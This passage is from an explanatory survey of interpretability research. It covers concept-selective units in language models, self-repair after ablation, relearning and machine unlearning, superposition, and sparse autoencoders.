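Qwen2.5-7B therefore has many units that can block or restore recall about one name when researchers strongly change their activations. It is much less certain that language models in general have such units. The method succeeded for five of 200 names in Llama and in Mistral, which suggests that those models mostly identify people and places in some other way, or that the method fails to find the right units.

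### Units for nouns and verbs

Grammar allows a broader test, because every sentence involves it. Saki Norouzi and colleagues studied Llama-3-8B, which has 458,752 feed-forward units in 32 layers. They collected unfinished sentences whose next word was almost certain to be a noun, a verb, an adjective or an adverb, and scored the units with the same method as for knowledge neurons. In each layer, they picked the units that most often ranked in the top 5 per cent for each category and, using a statistical test, kept those that appeared unevenly across the four categories. This left 5,228 units, or 1.1 per cent of the total.

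Switching off all 5,228 units changed the grammatical category of the predicted word in 41.2 per cent of cases on average, compared with 3.6 per cent when the same number of random units was switched off in each layer. The effect was largest for adjectives (59.2 per cent) and smallest for nouns (22.3 per cent).

The gap is large, but random units are a weak control here too, because the researchers had selected the 5,228 units for their influence on the next word. The influential units they discarded would have been a better control. In the last layer, for example, 202 units were influential, but only 97 passed the test for uneven use. Deleting the other 105 would show whether the effect comes from grammar or from influence in general.

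The researchers also switched off the units for all four categories together. A badly disrupted model might change the category of its next word only because it no longer produces sensible text. Switching off only the verb units and checking the effect on nouns would be closer to the class-by-class experiments with image classifiers.

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, intervened separately for each concept. They gave language models 60 statements from a personality questionnaire and asked which of five traits, such as extraversion, each statement described. They then raised the activations of units selective for a different trait and lowered those of units selective for the correct one. A classifier applied to the model's activations then predicted the new trait in up to about 80 per cent of cases, but the model's answers shifted to that trait in at most about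 50 per cent.

The activations can therefore indicate a different trait from the one in the model's output. The interventions also involved up to 30 per cent of the units in a layer or model, so they provide little evidence about single units.

### Units that reappear in other models

If a unit matters only because of the random weights a model started with, a second model trained the same way should have no counterpart to it. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) looked for counterparts in five GPT-2 Small models trained from different random weights. They recorded the models' activations on five million words and word fragments. For each unit in one model, they found the unit in another model whose activations correlated most closely with its own.

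With thousands of units to choose from, the best match will often look good by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search after randomly rotating the other model's layers, and subtracted the best correlation in this second search from the original one. They called a unit universal if the difference was above 0.5. By this standard, 4.74 per cent of units were universal a quarter of the way through training, and 5.71 per cent three-quarters of the way through. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raised the later figure to 11.33 per cent, and raising it to 0.6 reduced the figure to 2.41 per cent. More than 80 per cent of the universal units at one stage were still universal at the next.

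Setting all the universal units to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, especially when the units were in the first layer. Setting non-universal units to zero had little effect. The paper describes these as "all" non-universal units, which would be about 94 per cent of the total. It would be very surprising if deleting that many units had almost no effect, so the comparison may have used a smaller group, but the paper doesn't make this clear. As in Li and Janson's experiments with GPT-2, setting units to zero may also exaggerate their importance.

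A unit can also be universal without representing a single concept. It only has to respond to the same texts in both models, and those texts may share several features, or none that a person could name.

### Two definitions of importance

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, checked whether several reported similarities between brains and language models hold up when the measurements change. Their August 2026 audit covers 17 models from five families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 72 billion weights. One test concerns units selective for Chinese or English.

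The researchers ranked the units in each model by their importance for a language, set the top fraction to zero and measured how much the loss rose on new sentences in both languages. In their main analysis, a unit's importance was the average size of

a · ∂loss/∂a,

its activation multiplied by the slope of the loss. This is a quick estimate of what deleting the unit would do. It resembles the score for knowledge neurons but uses only the slope at the unit's normal activation.

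With this definition, deleting the Chinese units harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, the average loss per word or word fragment rose by 10.7 on a Chinese sentence and by 0.5 on an English one. A rise of 10.7 means the probability of the correct continuation typically fell by a factor of more than 40,000. Deleting the English units harmed English more than Chinese in only five models. In the other twelve, the difference could have been due to chance.

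For nine of the models, Wu and colleagues repeated the test with a simpler definition that ranked units by how much more active they were for one language than for the other. The Chinese units passed in seven of these models, and the English units also passed in seven. The results under the main definition would suggest that models have special units for Chinese but usually not for English, while those under the simpler definition give no reason to treat the two languages differently.

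The two definitions pick different units. Selecting by activity finds units that respond to English, while selecting by the slope finds units that currently influence the loss on English text, including some that may be just as important for Chinese.

Wu and colleagues also added the two differences together to test whether deleting a language's units tends to harm that language more overall. This sum was clearly positive in all 17 models, but it can be positive even when one of the differences is negative. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was +8.8 for the Chinese units and −4.2 for the English ones, so deleting the English units seemed to harm Chinese more. The estimates for individual models are also rough, because there were only 12 test sentences per language.

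The audit also includes a test of single units. Wu and colleagues found the units most selective for concepts such as Paris and fixed them at high activations. This made the text worse but didn't turn it towards the concept. Adding a direction that combined many units did turn the text towards the concept. For example, a story about a woman drinking her morning coffee now included a Parisian street and the Eiffel Tower.

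Differences between the experiments could explain why this seems to conflict with the injections in Qwen2.5-7B. Yona and colleagues injected units at the position of a missing name, in a question that already asked for a fact about someone or something. They also prepared the rest of the layer with average activations and chose the best strength for each name. Wu and colleagues did not test Qwen2.5-7B, but both studies included Llama-3.1-8B, where Yona and colleagues' injections worked for only five of the 200 names.

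## Whether deleted knowledge comes back

When researchers reverse the Obama unit in Qwen2.5-7B, the model stops answering questions about Obama. The facts must still be in its weights, because recall returns as soon as the intervention stops. In other cases, a network that no longer gives an answer may have lost the information or may still hold it without expressing it. Other parts of the network may also take over from the deleted ones, either at once or after more training, and accuracy alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

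### Compensation within a single run

In a transformer, later layers can make up for a deletion immediately, without any change to the weights. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward part. Both add their output to running totals that the model uses to compute a score for every possible next word.

A layer's importance can be measured in two ways. Its direct effect is how much its own output adds to the score of the model's top-scoring word. Its total effect is how far that score falls when the layer is ablated and later layers respond. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the two in a DeepMind language model with seven billion weights. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated a layer by replacing its output with the output it produced on other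 prompts.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect of a deletion was smaller than its direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since a deletion should also disturb the layers that follow. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Some late feed-forward layers normally lower the score of the favoured word, and after an ablation they lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

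Suppose layer A adds 5 to the score for "Paris", layer B adds 1 and layer C adds 2, for a total of 8. When someone deletes A, B adds 4.5 instead of 1, so the total falls by only 1.5. No other layer compensates for C, so deleting it lowers the total by the full 2. Ablation therefore ranks C above A, although A contributed two and a half times as much.

A drop of 1.5 can also occur without any backup. If A adds 5 and causes B to subtract 3.5, deleting A removes both effects. Ablation then correctly measures A's net contribution to the intact model, which was 1.5.

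Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found both kinds of response when they ablated single attention heads, the smaller components that make up an attention layer. They define

self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct effect.

In both examples with layer A, this gives −1.5 − (−5) = 3.5. On ordinary text, repair was incomplete on average and varied widely, even for the same head. The later components sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed, in which case deleting the head improved the prediction.

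Perhaps 30 per cent of the repair came from rescaling. Before computing the scores, the model divides the running totals by a measure of their size. Deleting a head usually makes the totals smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and magnifies everything that remains. Suppose the deleted head had added 0.5 to a score, leaving 15. If the rescaling magnifies that 15 by 2 per cent, it adds 0.3, recovering more than half of the loss without any other component taking over the head's work. Rushing and Nanda suspect that other instances of self-repair are also side effects of putting the model in a state that never occurred in training.

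Layers also cancel part of each other's output even when nothing has been deleted. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found this in five of seven model families. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When the researchers changed how much a layer contributed, the next layer's correction changed too. Deleting a layer should therefore also remove the next layer's correction of it, which would look like repair. But this can't explain all compensation. The pattern is absent in GPT-2, where earlier researchers had found "backup heads" that take over from deleted ones, and layer 20 in the DeepMind model doesn't directly follow layer 18.

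McGrath and colleagues think their results also affect how to read Morcos and colleagues' deletion experiments, because a network may compensate best for the loss of its most important components. This caution is reasonable, but none of the studies described here measured the Hydra effect in those image classifiers. Deleting one of the two identical cat units described earlier would also understate its importance, but for a different reason, since both units are active before any deletion.

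### Relearning a deleted concept

Retraining changes the weights, so a network can recover even if no other part could perform the deleted units' function at first. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, deleted units that respond to place names and tracked where the concept reappeared. They first trained three language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then ranked each model's units by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model.

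DistilBERT's F1 score fell from 0.937 to 0.034. F1 combines precision with the share of names found and has a maximum of 1. The score rose to 0.915 after two epochs of retraining and to 0.928 after eight.

Deleting half the units lowered the score for place names by 95 per cent and the score for all names by 96 per cent, so the damage was not specific to places. In DistilGPT2, deleting the place-name units lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas deleting the same number of random units lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The place-name units thus mattered less to that model than random ones. The model recovered from both deletions and ended up slightly better than before, which suggests that its original training stopped too early.

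The concept seemed to move to earlier layers. Before the deletion, DistilBERT's last layer had the largest share of the units most responsive to place names, 22 per cent. After retraining, its share was 9 per cent, and the largest share, 20 per cent, was two layers earlier. DistilGPT2 changed similarly, while in GPT-2 the responsive units were spread fairly evenly across layers after retraining. But these figures are based on each unit's rank within its model, so some units will always count as the most responsive, even if none responds strongly to places.

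One unit in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words were "Palestinian", "Maltese", "Egyptian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight epochs, "Bronze" was back on the list, along with "Maltese" and "Malaysian". The unit now responded to words related to places but kept part of its original role.

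In DistilBERT, units that came to represent the concept after the deletion had often responded to similar words before it. Lo and colleagues suggest that such units were "primed" to relearn the concept, but warn that the relationship is unclear.

The fast recovery doesn't show that traces of the concept had survived. The models originally needed only three epochs to learn the task, so regaining most of the performance in two is not obviously faster. The retraining text also contained labelled place names, and a model with no trace of the concept could have learned from those.

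### Removing the largest weights

Some deletions seem to do lasting damage. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* uses "neuron" for a single weight, so its deletions remove connections rather than whole units. The researchers sorted all of a trained network's weights by absolute size and divided them into ten equal groups. They set one group to zero, held it there, and retrained the other weights for 20 epochs.

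On CIFAR-10, two ResNets recovered after the researchers deleted any group of weights except the one with the largest weights. Deleting that group left them at chance accuracy, though the paper's abstract gives a much smaller lasting drop of 10 to 20 per cent. When the researchers deleted narrower slices of the top tenth, only deleting a slice around the largest 0.1 per cent caused damage that retraining couldn't repair.

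A network at chance after 20 epochs has failed to learn even what a new network could learn from the same pictures, so this result is weak evidence that a few weights held irreplaceable knowledge. The paper suggests that the network may have lost too much capacity. That is probably not the whole explanation, because Lo and colleagues cite a study in which networks trained from scratch with many connections randomly deleted matched complete networks. Removing the largest weights may instead have left the ResNets in a state where training couldn't improve them. Training new networks with the same connections missing from the start would test this.

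### What counts as erasure

Selective forgetting means removing what a network learned from particular training data while keeping the rest. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020) explains why a changed output doesn't prove that the information is gone. Suppose someone removes the output for 9 from a network that recognises digits, and the network now labels every 9 at random as another digit. Its earlier layers may still respond to 9s exactly as before.

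Random answers can even reveal the deletion. A network that had never seen a 9 would probably label most 9s as 4 or 7, which look similar, and few as 0. Comparing the network with one that never saw the data is therefore a better test of forgetting.

Golatkar and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let D be all the training data, D_f the part to forget and D_r the rest. Training involves chance and produces different weights w each time, so the definition compares distributions of weights. S is the procedure that removes information from the weights, and f is a calculation that someone might use to extract information from them. Forgetting is complete with respect to f if

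KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | D_r) ) = 0,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and S₀ is some procedure that doesn't depend on D_f. The first distribution comes from networks that trained on everything and then went through S. The second comes from networks that never saw D_f. If the divergence is zero, the result of f gives no clue about which kind of network produced it.

A network can meet this standard and still contain some information about the forgotten data. A network that has forgotten one person's face can still predict from all the other faces that this one probably has two eyes.

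Nobody can try every possible f. But the divergence for any f is never larger than the divergence between the two distributions of weights, so it is enough to make that one small. Replacing all the weights with a constant would reduce it to zero and also ruin the network. Golatkar and colleagues therefore minimise

E[ loss on D_r ] + λ · KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | D_r) ),

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on forgetting and less on accuracy. In practice they have to approximate the divergence. Their method shifts the weights and adds noise, with the most noise where the retained data depend least on the exact values.

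"Learning by Forgetting and the Jennifer Aniston Neuron in Deep Neural Networks" also compares two networks trained from the same random seed, one with pictures of the digit 5 and one without. Only some of the filters differed between the two networks. The forgetting procedure destroyed the filters specific to 5s and left the others intact. The filters specific to 5s resemble units for a single concept, but the definition works equally well if the information about 5s is spread over many units.

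### Unlearning in language models

Developers of language models sometimes need to remove private or copyrighted text. Retraining a large model without that text costs too much, so researchers have developed cheaper methods, called machine unlearning, that adjust the existing weights. They then test whether the removed knowledge returns when someone trains the model further.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, applied six unlearning methods to the language model Yi-6B. At the strongest setting they tried for a single removal, one method lowered accuracy on the data to be forgotten from 78.9 to 66.2 per cent. One round of training on the same data raised it to about 77 per cent, but the model could have learned the answers afresh, so this is weak evidence that the knowledge had survived. Training on related or unrelated text also raised accuracy, though more slowly,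 and new learning is a less likely explanation there.

When Xu and colleagues made many removals in a row, performance sometimes collapsed on all data but recovered fully after brief training, so even a total collapse doesn't prove that the information is gone. When training failed to restore the forgotten knowledge, the model had usually lost its other abilities too. They found only one case of seemingly permanent loss limited to the targeted knowledge.

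*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examines training unlearned models on harmless text that doesn't include the removed content. The models tend to recover that content anyway, whereas a model that had never seen it ideally would not. Recovery after this training is better evidence that traces of the content survived than recovery after training on the removed data, because the harmless text doesn't supply the answers.

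Other studies suggest how knowledge can survive unlearning. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), activations before and after unlearning were almost the same in the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only in the later ones, which evidently steered the output away from the target. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes units that learn during unlearning to suppress the target knowledge without erasing it. Further training can weaken these units and let the knowledge reappear.

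In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long knowledge survives after it disappears from the output. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand into several equivalent combinations, much as one meaning can have several wordings. They then continued training on sequences that used only some of these combinations (half of them in one experiment).

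The models soon stopped producing the missing combinations. But when one of these appeared in the input, the models' activations were almost the same as for an equivalent combination still in use, and the models could use it to predict what came next. This ability began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

The models stopped producing the combinations after a time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the internal representations took a time proportional to 1/η² to fade. The difference makes sense if training pushes the output steadily in one direction while the representations drift randomly. After t random steps of size η, the typical distance from the start is about η√t, so reaching a distance d takes about d²/η² steps.

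Luo and colleagues saw a similar delay in a model trained on text in two languages and then on only one. They never explicitly trained the models to avoid the missing combinations, as many unlearning methods do with their targets, so the timescales may differ for those methods.

Two further studies compare unlearned networks with networks retrained without the data, as Golatkar and colleagues' definition requires. In *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove that two such networks can give the same outputs but rely on different features, and that a single training step on their output layers can then make their outputs differ. They tested eight unlearning methods and found that models that did well on standard tests often failed to recover the retrained network's features. This mismatch predicted how far the two networks would diverge in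 later training.

An unlearned network can differ from a retrained one for reasons other than traces of the removed data. Dolgova and colleagues also show that leaving out even a tiny share of the data can make a retrained network learn features the original never had. Retrained networks also differ from one another because they start from different random weights. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) accounts for this by comparing unlearned image classifiers with many retrained ones. The unlearned classifiers still differed from the retrained ones by more than the normal variation among them, and the paper links these differences to information returning during further training.

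### What recovery says about where a concept was

If a concept returns after training on text that doesn't contain it, some information about it must have survived outside the deleted or suppressed parts. If it returns only after training on new examples of it, as in Lo and colleagues' experiment, the remaining units can learn to represent it, but the deleted units may have been the only ones that represented it in the original network.

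To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to compare how fast two networks learn the concept, one that has lost it and one that never had it. If the first needs 100 training steps and the second needs 1,000, traces of the concept probably survived in the first. If both need 1,000, the first is probably relearning it from scratch.

Even a clear head start in relearning wouldn't show where the traces were. They could be in a few spare copies of the deleted units or spread thinly over many others. A network that still has units for nationalities might also relearn place names quickly without having kept any of them, so for a fair comparison the second network would need to have learned the same nationalities.

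## Why a network would or would not give a concept its own unit

Deleting a unit removes a concept that training has stored in that unit alone, but has little effect on a concept spread over many units. Theory can't determine which arrangement a particular network has, but it can explain what makes each one more likely.

### More concepts than units

One argument against dedicated units is that a network may have too few of them. Each layer of Llama-3-8B has 14,336 feed-forward units, so a layer that had to represent 30,000 objects, perhaps as many as an adult recognises, couldn't give each its own unit. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* treats this as a case of the pigeonhole principle, by which at least two pigeons must share a hole if there are more pigeons than holes.

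The principle shows that not every concept can have its own unit, but any particular concept still could. In this example, 14,335 objects could each have a unit if all the others shared the last one. A network can also ignore concepts that contribute little to its task.

Representing concepts as directions instead of single units doesn't remove the limit. Knauer and Rodner point out that a layer can't have more concepts at right angles to each other than it has units. Right angles matter because they keep activity along one direction from changing the readings along the others.

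A layer can hold far more concepts if their directions only have to be nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a mathematical result that the number of such directions can grow exponentially with the number of units. The paper calls a property of the input, such as a floppy ear or a mention of a particular person, a "feature", and it calls storing more features than there are units "superposition". In superposition, each active feature interferes slightly with the readings for others. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two interfering features then rarely occur together.

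### Three concepts on two units

Suppose a layer with two units, A and B, has to represent cats, violins and tractors. Each concept has a direction, written as the activation of A followed by that of B:

cat = (0, 1), violin = (−0.87, −0.5), tractor = (0.87, −0.5).

These directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. To measure how strongly a concept is present, the next layer multiplies each of the two activations by the concept's corresponding number, adds the products and replaces a negative result with zero.

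| Present in the picture | Activations of A and B | Readings for cat, violin, tractor | Readings with negatives cut to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0, 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Violin | −0.87, −0.5 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Tractor | 0.87, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Cat and violin | −0.87, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Two units are enough to read any one of the three concepts perfectly when it appears alone. When two appear together, each one's reading is half as strong, and when all three appear together, the units respond as they would to an empty picture.

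If unit A is fixed at zero, a cat still produces (0, 1), so its reading is still 1. A violin and a tractor both produce (0, −0.5), which gives a reading of 0.25 for each. The next layer can detect that one of the two is present but not which one. Deleting unit A has damaged two concepts without entirely removing either, and has left the third intact.

Deleting unit A harms violins as much as tractors. Recording from the unit would not have predicted this, because its highest activations all come from tractors, which makes it look like a tractor unit. Deleting unit B removes cats completely, because the direction for cats lies along that unit alone, and lowers the readings for violins and tractors from 1 to about 0.75.

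In a larger layer, a concept can be spread across more units. If its direction has equal weights on 100 units, each weight is 0.1 in size, and deleting one unit lowers the reading only from 1 to 0.99. If many concepts share that unit, deleting it weakens each of them slightly but removes none. Deleting a single bed unit made one real image classifier much worse at recognising youth hostels, so real classifiers evidently don't spread every concept this thinly.

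### When sharing pays

Whether the triangle is a good arrangement depends on how often the three concepts occur. Suppose each is present with probability p, independently of the others, and count the squared error of the readings. A single concept causes no error, two cause an error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and three cause an error of 3. The expected error is

3p²(1 − p) · 0.5 + p³ · 3 = 1.5p²(1 + p).

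The alternative is to give cats and violins a unit each and always guess p for tractors, which has an expected error of p(1 − p). If each concept is present 5 per cent of the time, the triangle's error is 0.004 and the alternative's is 0.048. If each is present half the time, the errors are 0.56 and 0.25, so dedicated units are better. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3.

Elhage and colleagues let small networks find the arrangement themselves. A network receives a list of feature values x, compresses it to a shorter list h and tries to recover the original:

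h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared errors, with more important features counting more. In one experiment the networks had to compress five features into two numbers. When features were present all the time, a network kept the two most important at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposites. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

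Without the cut-off at zero, superposition never appeared. The reason is visible in the loss for an input with only one active feature at full strength. Apart from the weighting by importance, it is

Σᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²,

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second is the interference. In the triangle, Wⱼ · Wᵢ is −0.5 for every pair, so the cut-off reduces the interference to zero. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions give each other a reading of about 0.31, which a negative bias b can cancel.

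A network can also mix these strategies. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same model with equally important features. It distinguishes full representation from partial representation, in which a network drops some features even though the ones it keeps overlap.

Elhage and colleagues found that when features often occurred together, networks tended to store them at right angles, or side by side if there was no room. When a network had room for only one of two such features, it stored their combination. A single unit for *Friends*, instead of separate units for Aniston and Kudrow, would save space in a similar way, though nobody has shown that this is how CLIP's *Friends* unit or the original Aniston cell came about.

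As superposition formed, the toy networks also became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks, because an attacker could change the value read for one feature by changing other features. This fits Leavitt and Morcos's finding that less selective image classifiers did worse under attack. Elhage and colleagues hesitate to attribute real networks' vulnerability to superposition, because there are other explanations.

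### Why a cut-off in each unit favours single units

In the triangle example, units A and B have no special status, because rotating all three directions by the same angle would leave every reading unchanged. The same is true of the running totals inside a transformer, so there is little reason to expect a single number in them to match a concept.

Most units in image classifiers, and those in a transformer's feed-forward layers, apply a nonlinear function to the weighted sum of their inputs. Suppose two units each replace negative sums with zero, and one represents cats while the other represents violins, so that a cat produces (1, 0) and a violin produces (0, 1). Neither concept produces a negative sum, so the cut-off changes nothing, and the network can still detect both concepts when they occur together.

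Rotating both directions by 45 degrees puts cats at (0.71, 0.71) and violins at (−0.71, 0.71). The cut-off turns a violin into (0, 0.71). A cat and a violin together add up to (0, 1.41), which is also the result for a violin of double strength. The next layer receives the same input in both cases, even though only one includes a cat. The cut-off doesn't cause this loss of information when each concept has its own unit.

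Elhage and colleagues call the units of such a layer a "privileged basis". The cut-off makes features more likely to line up with units but doesn't guarantee it. When they added a cut-off to the middle layer of networks with ten features and five units, the result depended on how often the features occurred. If each feature was present at least half the time, every feature the network kept had its own unit. If each was present 20 to 50 per cent of the time, the three most important features still had their own units, while the next three shared two. At 4 per cent or less, each of the ten features corresponded to a different one of the ten possible pairs of units.

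The same network can therefore contain dedicated and shared units. However, these networks were the best of 1,000 for each setting. Elhage and colleagues also found that the networks used the cut-off only when necessary, which makes them a poor model of real layers. Image classifiers provide better evidence that units have a special status, because deleting a unit harmed the worst-hit class more than deleting a random direction did.

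A unit that responds to several unrelated things isn't proof of superposition either. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways this can happen. In one, the features are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the units, as with cats and violins after the 45-degree rotation. Both concepts then affect both units, even though there are enough units for each concept to have its own.

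### Holding several things at once

Sharing units between concepts can cause ambiguity when a task requires a network to represent several things at the same time. Suppose four words correspond to the patterns 1100, 0011, 1010 and 0101 on four units. Activating the first two words together gives 1111, and so does activating the last two. The combined pattern doesn't show which pair produced it, a problem psychologists call the superposition catastrophe.

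With one unit per word, the problem disappears. University of Bristol's *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (2014) illustrates this with units for RACHEL, MONICA and JOEY, which stay distinguishable when all three are active. (Rachel is Aniston's character in *Friends*.)

The press release summarises work by Bowers, who defends localist coding, and his colleagues. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition* (2014), they trained a recurrent network to hold several words in short-term memory. The network developed units for single letters and single words, and it developed more of them when it had to hold more words at once.

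A second study, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015), tested when this happens, using a network with 200 hidden units. The network had to repeat lists of up to nine three-letter words, counting pairs such as "ea" as one letter. The lists drew on a vocabulary of either 30 or 300 of the 1,000 possible words.

They scored each unit's selectivity for a letter as its lowest activation on any word containing the letter minus its highest activation on any other word. Any score above zero therefore meets the strict localist standard that no unit in AlexNet's last hidden layer met. Only the network trained on lists from the large vocabulary developed clearly selective units. There, 33 units each responded selectively to one of 23 letters, with scores above 0.1 in magnitude. One unit was active for every word with a K and for no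 others. Networks that learned one word at a time had no such units with either vocabulary.

Bowers and colleagues suggest that a network with a small vocabulary can resolve an ambiguous blend by guessing the most likely familiar words. With 300 words, too many combinations fit the same blend for guessing to work. In support of this explanation, the small-vocabulary network failed almost completely on lists of new words, whereas the large-vocabulary network repeated them well. However, a network that learned the same 30 words one at a time got 59 per cent of new words right, and 81 per cent after more training, so the small vocabulary alone doesn't explain the failure. The large-vocabulary network also trained five times as long on lists, which may have contributed to its selectivity.

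These results weaken Hinton and colleagues' argument that generalisation needs distributed representations. A network with units for letters can store a word it has never encountered as a new combination of familiar letters. The code for each letter is local, although one could still call the code for a word distributed because it consists of several active units.

Bowers and colleagues also deleted the selective units one at a time. On average, the network then failed on about a quarter of the words containing the letter that unit responded to, and on almost none of the others. Two units responded to the letter i. Deleting the one with a selectivity of 0.42 made the network fail on every word with an i, while deleting the one with a selectivity of 0.99 caused no errors. So even under conditions that favour dedicated units, selectivity is a poor guide to how much the network needs a unit.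 The more selective unit may have been redundant.

Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" to mean that a layer stores more features than it has units, whether or not any two are active at the same time, while Bowers and colleagues use it to mean that several items are active on the same units at once. *On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks to support* (Garagnani, 2024) also uses "superpose" in the second sense. Despite this difference in terms, the findings agree, because overlapping directions work when features rarely occur together, and a memory for lists makes them occur together all the time.

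### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists have another explanation for cells that respond to several things. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* traces the term "mixed selectivity" to Rigotti and colleagues, who introduced it in 2013 for cells in the prefrontal cortex that encode combinations of variables during a complex task. The weight of each variable differs from cell to cell, so the population doesn't divide into distinct types. On this view, a highly selective cell could be at one end of a continuous range.

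The combination has to be nonlinear to be useful. Suppose a monkey must press a button for a red circle or a blue square, but not for a red square or a blue circle. Let r be 1 for red and 0 for blue, and c be 1 for a circle and 0 for a square. No weighted sum of r and c can separate the two pairs, because its values for the red circle and blue square add up to the same total as its values for the red square and blue circle. A cell that fires only for red circles supplies the product rc. With that product, the sum 1 − r − c + 2rc is 1 when the monkey should press and 0 when it shouldn't.

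Mixed cells thus let later cells solve many different tasks by simple addition, as *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* also explains. The drawback of mixed selectivity is that a code that separates every combination doesn't by itself reveal what the combinations have in common. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that, over several days of learning a task, cells moved from random nonlinear mixtures to simpler, more structured selectivity, which helped in applying the learned rule to new pictures. The recordings come from the prefrontal cortex, so they don't show how the concept cells of the medial temporal lobe develop.

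### Searching for directions with sparse autoencoders

If a network stores concepts in superposition, there are more meaningful directions than units, and a researcher has to find them. Leavitt and Morcos's search for selective combinations of units used rotations, which produce only as many directions as there are units, all at right angles. A sparse autoencoder has no such limit. Mao and colleagues give the standard calculation:

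z = ReLU(Wa + b), â = Wᵀz, loss = ‖â − a‖² + α‖z‖₁.

Here a is the list of a layer's activations, z is a longer list of feature activations, and â is the reconstruction of a. Each feature adds its direction (a row of W) to â in proportion to its activation. The first part of the loss is the squared difference between â and a. The second is α times the sum of the feature activations, so the autoencoder gets a lower loss by using few features.

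The triangle example shows why this can recover overlapping directions. A violin produces the activations (−0.87, −0.5). If the autoencoder's directions all lie along the two units, reconstructing these activations takes 0.87 of one direction and 0.5 of another, a total of 1.37. If the autoencoder has the three triangle directions, it takes only 1 of the violin direction. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is 1.37α with the directions along the units and α with the triangle directions, so training favours the triangle.

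The penalty also makes every reconstruction slightly too weak. If the autoencoder multiplies the correct direction by z, the loss is (1 − z)² + αz, which is lowest at z = 1 − α/2 rather than z = 1.

The best-known result comes from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied sparse autoencoders to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the researchers found millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic reports that this feature, a combination of units, is active when the bridge appears in a picture or in English, Japanese, Chinese or Greek text. This resembles a concept cell's response to both a picture and a name, except that the response comes from a combination of units instead of a single one. When the researchers amplified the feature, Claude's replies began to focus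 on the bridge.

The demonstration shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that it is normally active only on text about the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by Anthropic's own automated rating, the median text that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge. The texts that activate it most strongly are about the bridge, but they are a small part of what activates it, as with the butterfly unit in AlexNet. The post also objects that the intervention used a tenfold activation, which raises the same doubt as the strongest injections in Qwen2.5-7B.

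### Whether single units serve as well

Doubts about sparse autoencoders have renewed interest in single units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) lists several problems with these autoencoders. The reconstruction leaves out part of the original activations, and nobody can interpret the missing part. One concept can split into several features, or a narrow feature can absorb some cases that a broader one should cover. Training the autoencoder takes extra computation, and methods that use labelled examples often do better.

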